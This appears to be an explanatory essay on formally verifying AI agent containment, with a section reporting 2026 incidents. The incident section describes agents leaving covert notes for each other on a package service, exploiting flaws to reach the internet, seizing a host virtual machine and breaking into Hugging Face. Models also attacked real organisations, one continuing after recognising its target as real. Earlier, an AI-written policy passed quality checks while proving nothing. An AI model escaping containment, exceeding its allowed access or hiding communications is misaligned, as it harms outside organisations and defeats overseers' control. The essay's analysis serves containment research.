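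Write Π(s, a, e, s′) if the policy accepts a step in which the framework starts in state s, receives action a, causes the outside effect e and ends in state s′. The theorem is that, for every sequence of actions the model could return,

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

When the AI model returns a forbidden action, the framework must not cause any outside effect. The proof uses refinement, as seL4's does, to show that this policy holds for a simple formal model of the framework and then for a more detailed one.

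They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The proof tool Dafny checked that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny then turned the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted effects.

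The theorem assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework. A capability kernel could enforce much of this. If the model runs in a component whose only outgoing capability leads to the framework, the kernel forces every action through the framework. The Python software that runs the framework would still need to work correctly.

The result is also stronger when the actions are narrow. "Read a file in this folder" is easy to judge, but if an approved tool can run any command, the proof guarantees little more than that the agent used that tool. At the software company, a proof that the agent calls only "publish" would not have protected the customer records.

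AI models wrote most of the formal material, which caused a problem in one experiment. The model that wrote the policy could see the framework's code, and it left a field empty because the template did not fit the program. The rule about that field was then trivially true because there was nothing to check, and it passed all three of the researchers' quality tests. Hiding the code from the model avoided the error in that case, but Moon and Varshney conclude that they need another test.

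| Work | Proved | Tested | Proposed or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticOS | Nothing | Nothing | The whole design |
| Tether | The policy's properties, for every sequence of simple actions | The translation of system calls, and attacks on coding agents | Linux and the recording of system calls work correctly |
| Containment verification | PocketFlow's policy, for every action of the permitted types | The Python version, on permitted and forbidden actions | No outside effect bypasses the framework |

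### The incidents of 2026

Real agents got out of their intended limits several times in 2026, and the causes differed.

In May, agents that OpenAI was training began to leave notes for each other on an internal service for downloading software packages. OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. A better kernel would not have prevented it, because the agents were using authority that people had granted them, but limiting the credentials to downloads would have.

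Later, during cybersecurity tests in July, agents broke through the boundary itself, using a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Two agents also separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test environment. Agents then used exposed passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

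Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection in place. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

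OpenClaw's users had a different problem with malicious "skills", which are add-ons that users can install in such agents. Pirch and colleagues report that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of them in February. An add-on that runs with the agent's access can misuse that access without breaking out of any confinement.

| Event | Cause | What a verified kernel could have changed |
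|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave notes on the package service | Granted authority | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through that service | Broken boundary, in a service above the kernel | Little, unless a separate gateway had limited the service's own network access |
| OpenAI's agents take over the host virtual machine | Broken boundary | Possibly this step, if the flaw was in code that the proofs would cover |
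| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Broken boundary, and exposed passwords | How far an attacker could spread from one server, but not logins with valid passwords |
| Claude models reach three organisations | Misconfigured boundary | Nothing by itself |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Granted authority | The damage, if each skill had its own narrow capabilities |

The package service resembles the build server in the invented example. Agents were allowed to send it requests, and it was allowed to use the network. A perfect kernel would have enforced both permissions, but it would not have stopped the agents from exploiting the service between them and the network.

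In Anthropic's case, a kernel would have allowed the open connection as reliably as it would have blocked a closed one. A complete written list of connections, like the capDL descriptions used with seL4, might have revealed the mistake, but only if someone at either company had compared it with the instructions. Once the connection was open, the outcome depended on the model. In four runs, an older model identified its target as real and continued anyway. The newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, although Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

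These classifications rely largely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI invited the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to examine its incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier message board is OpenAI's own. A kernel also cannot make people act on an alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

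### Harm through permitted outputs

An agent can also do harm just by answering a question. For example, a medical assistant might wrongly tell someone with chest pain that they can safely wait until Monday. The reply uses the channel the owner provided for replies, and a kernel or a framework that checks types of action would treat it exactly like good advice. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. *Sapien* makes a similar point about email, since no exact rule can decide whether a message summarises a document faithfully. A designer could limit the assistant to a few approved sentences, such as "Call a doctor now", but it would then be little more useful than a leaflet. Zhao and colleagues want a person to take responsibility for decisions such as following medical advice. That works if the person is a doctor who can recognise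 a bad answer, but most people who ask an assistant about chest pain are not doctors.
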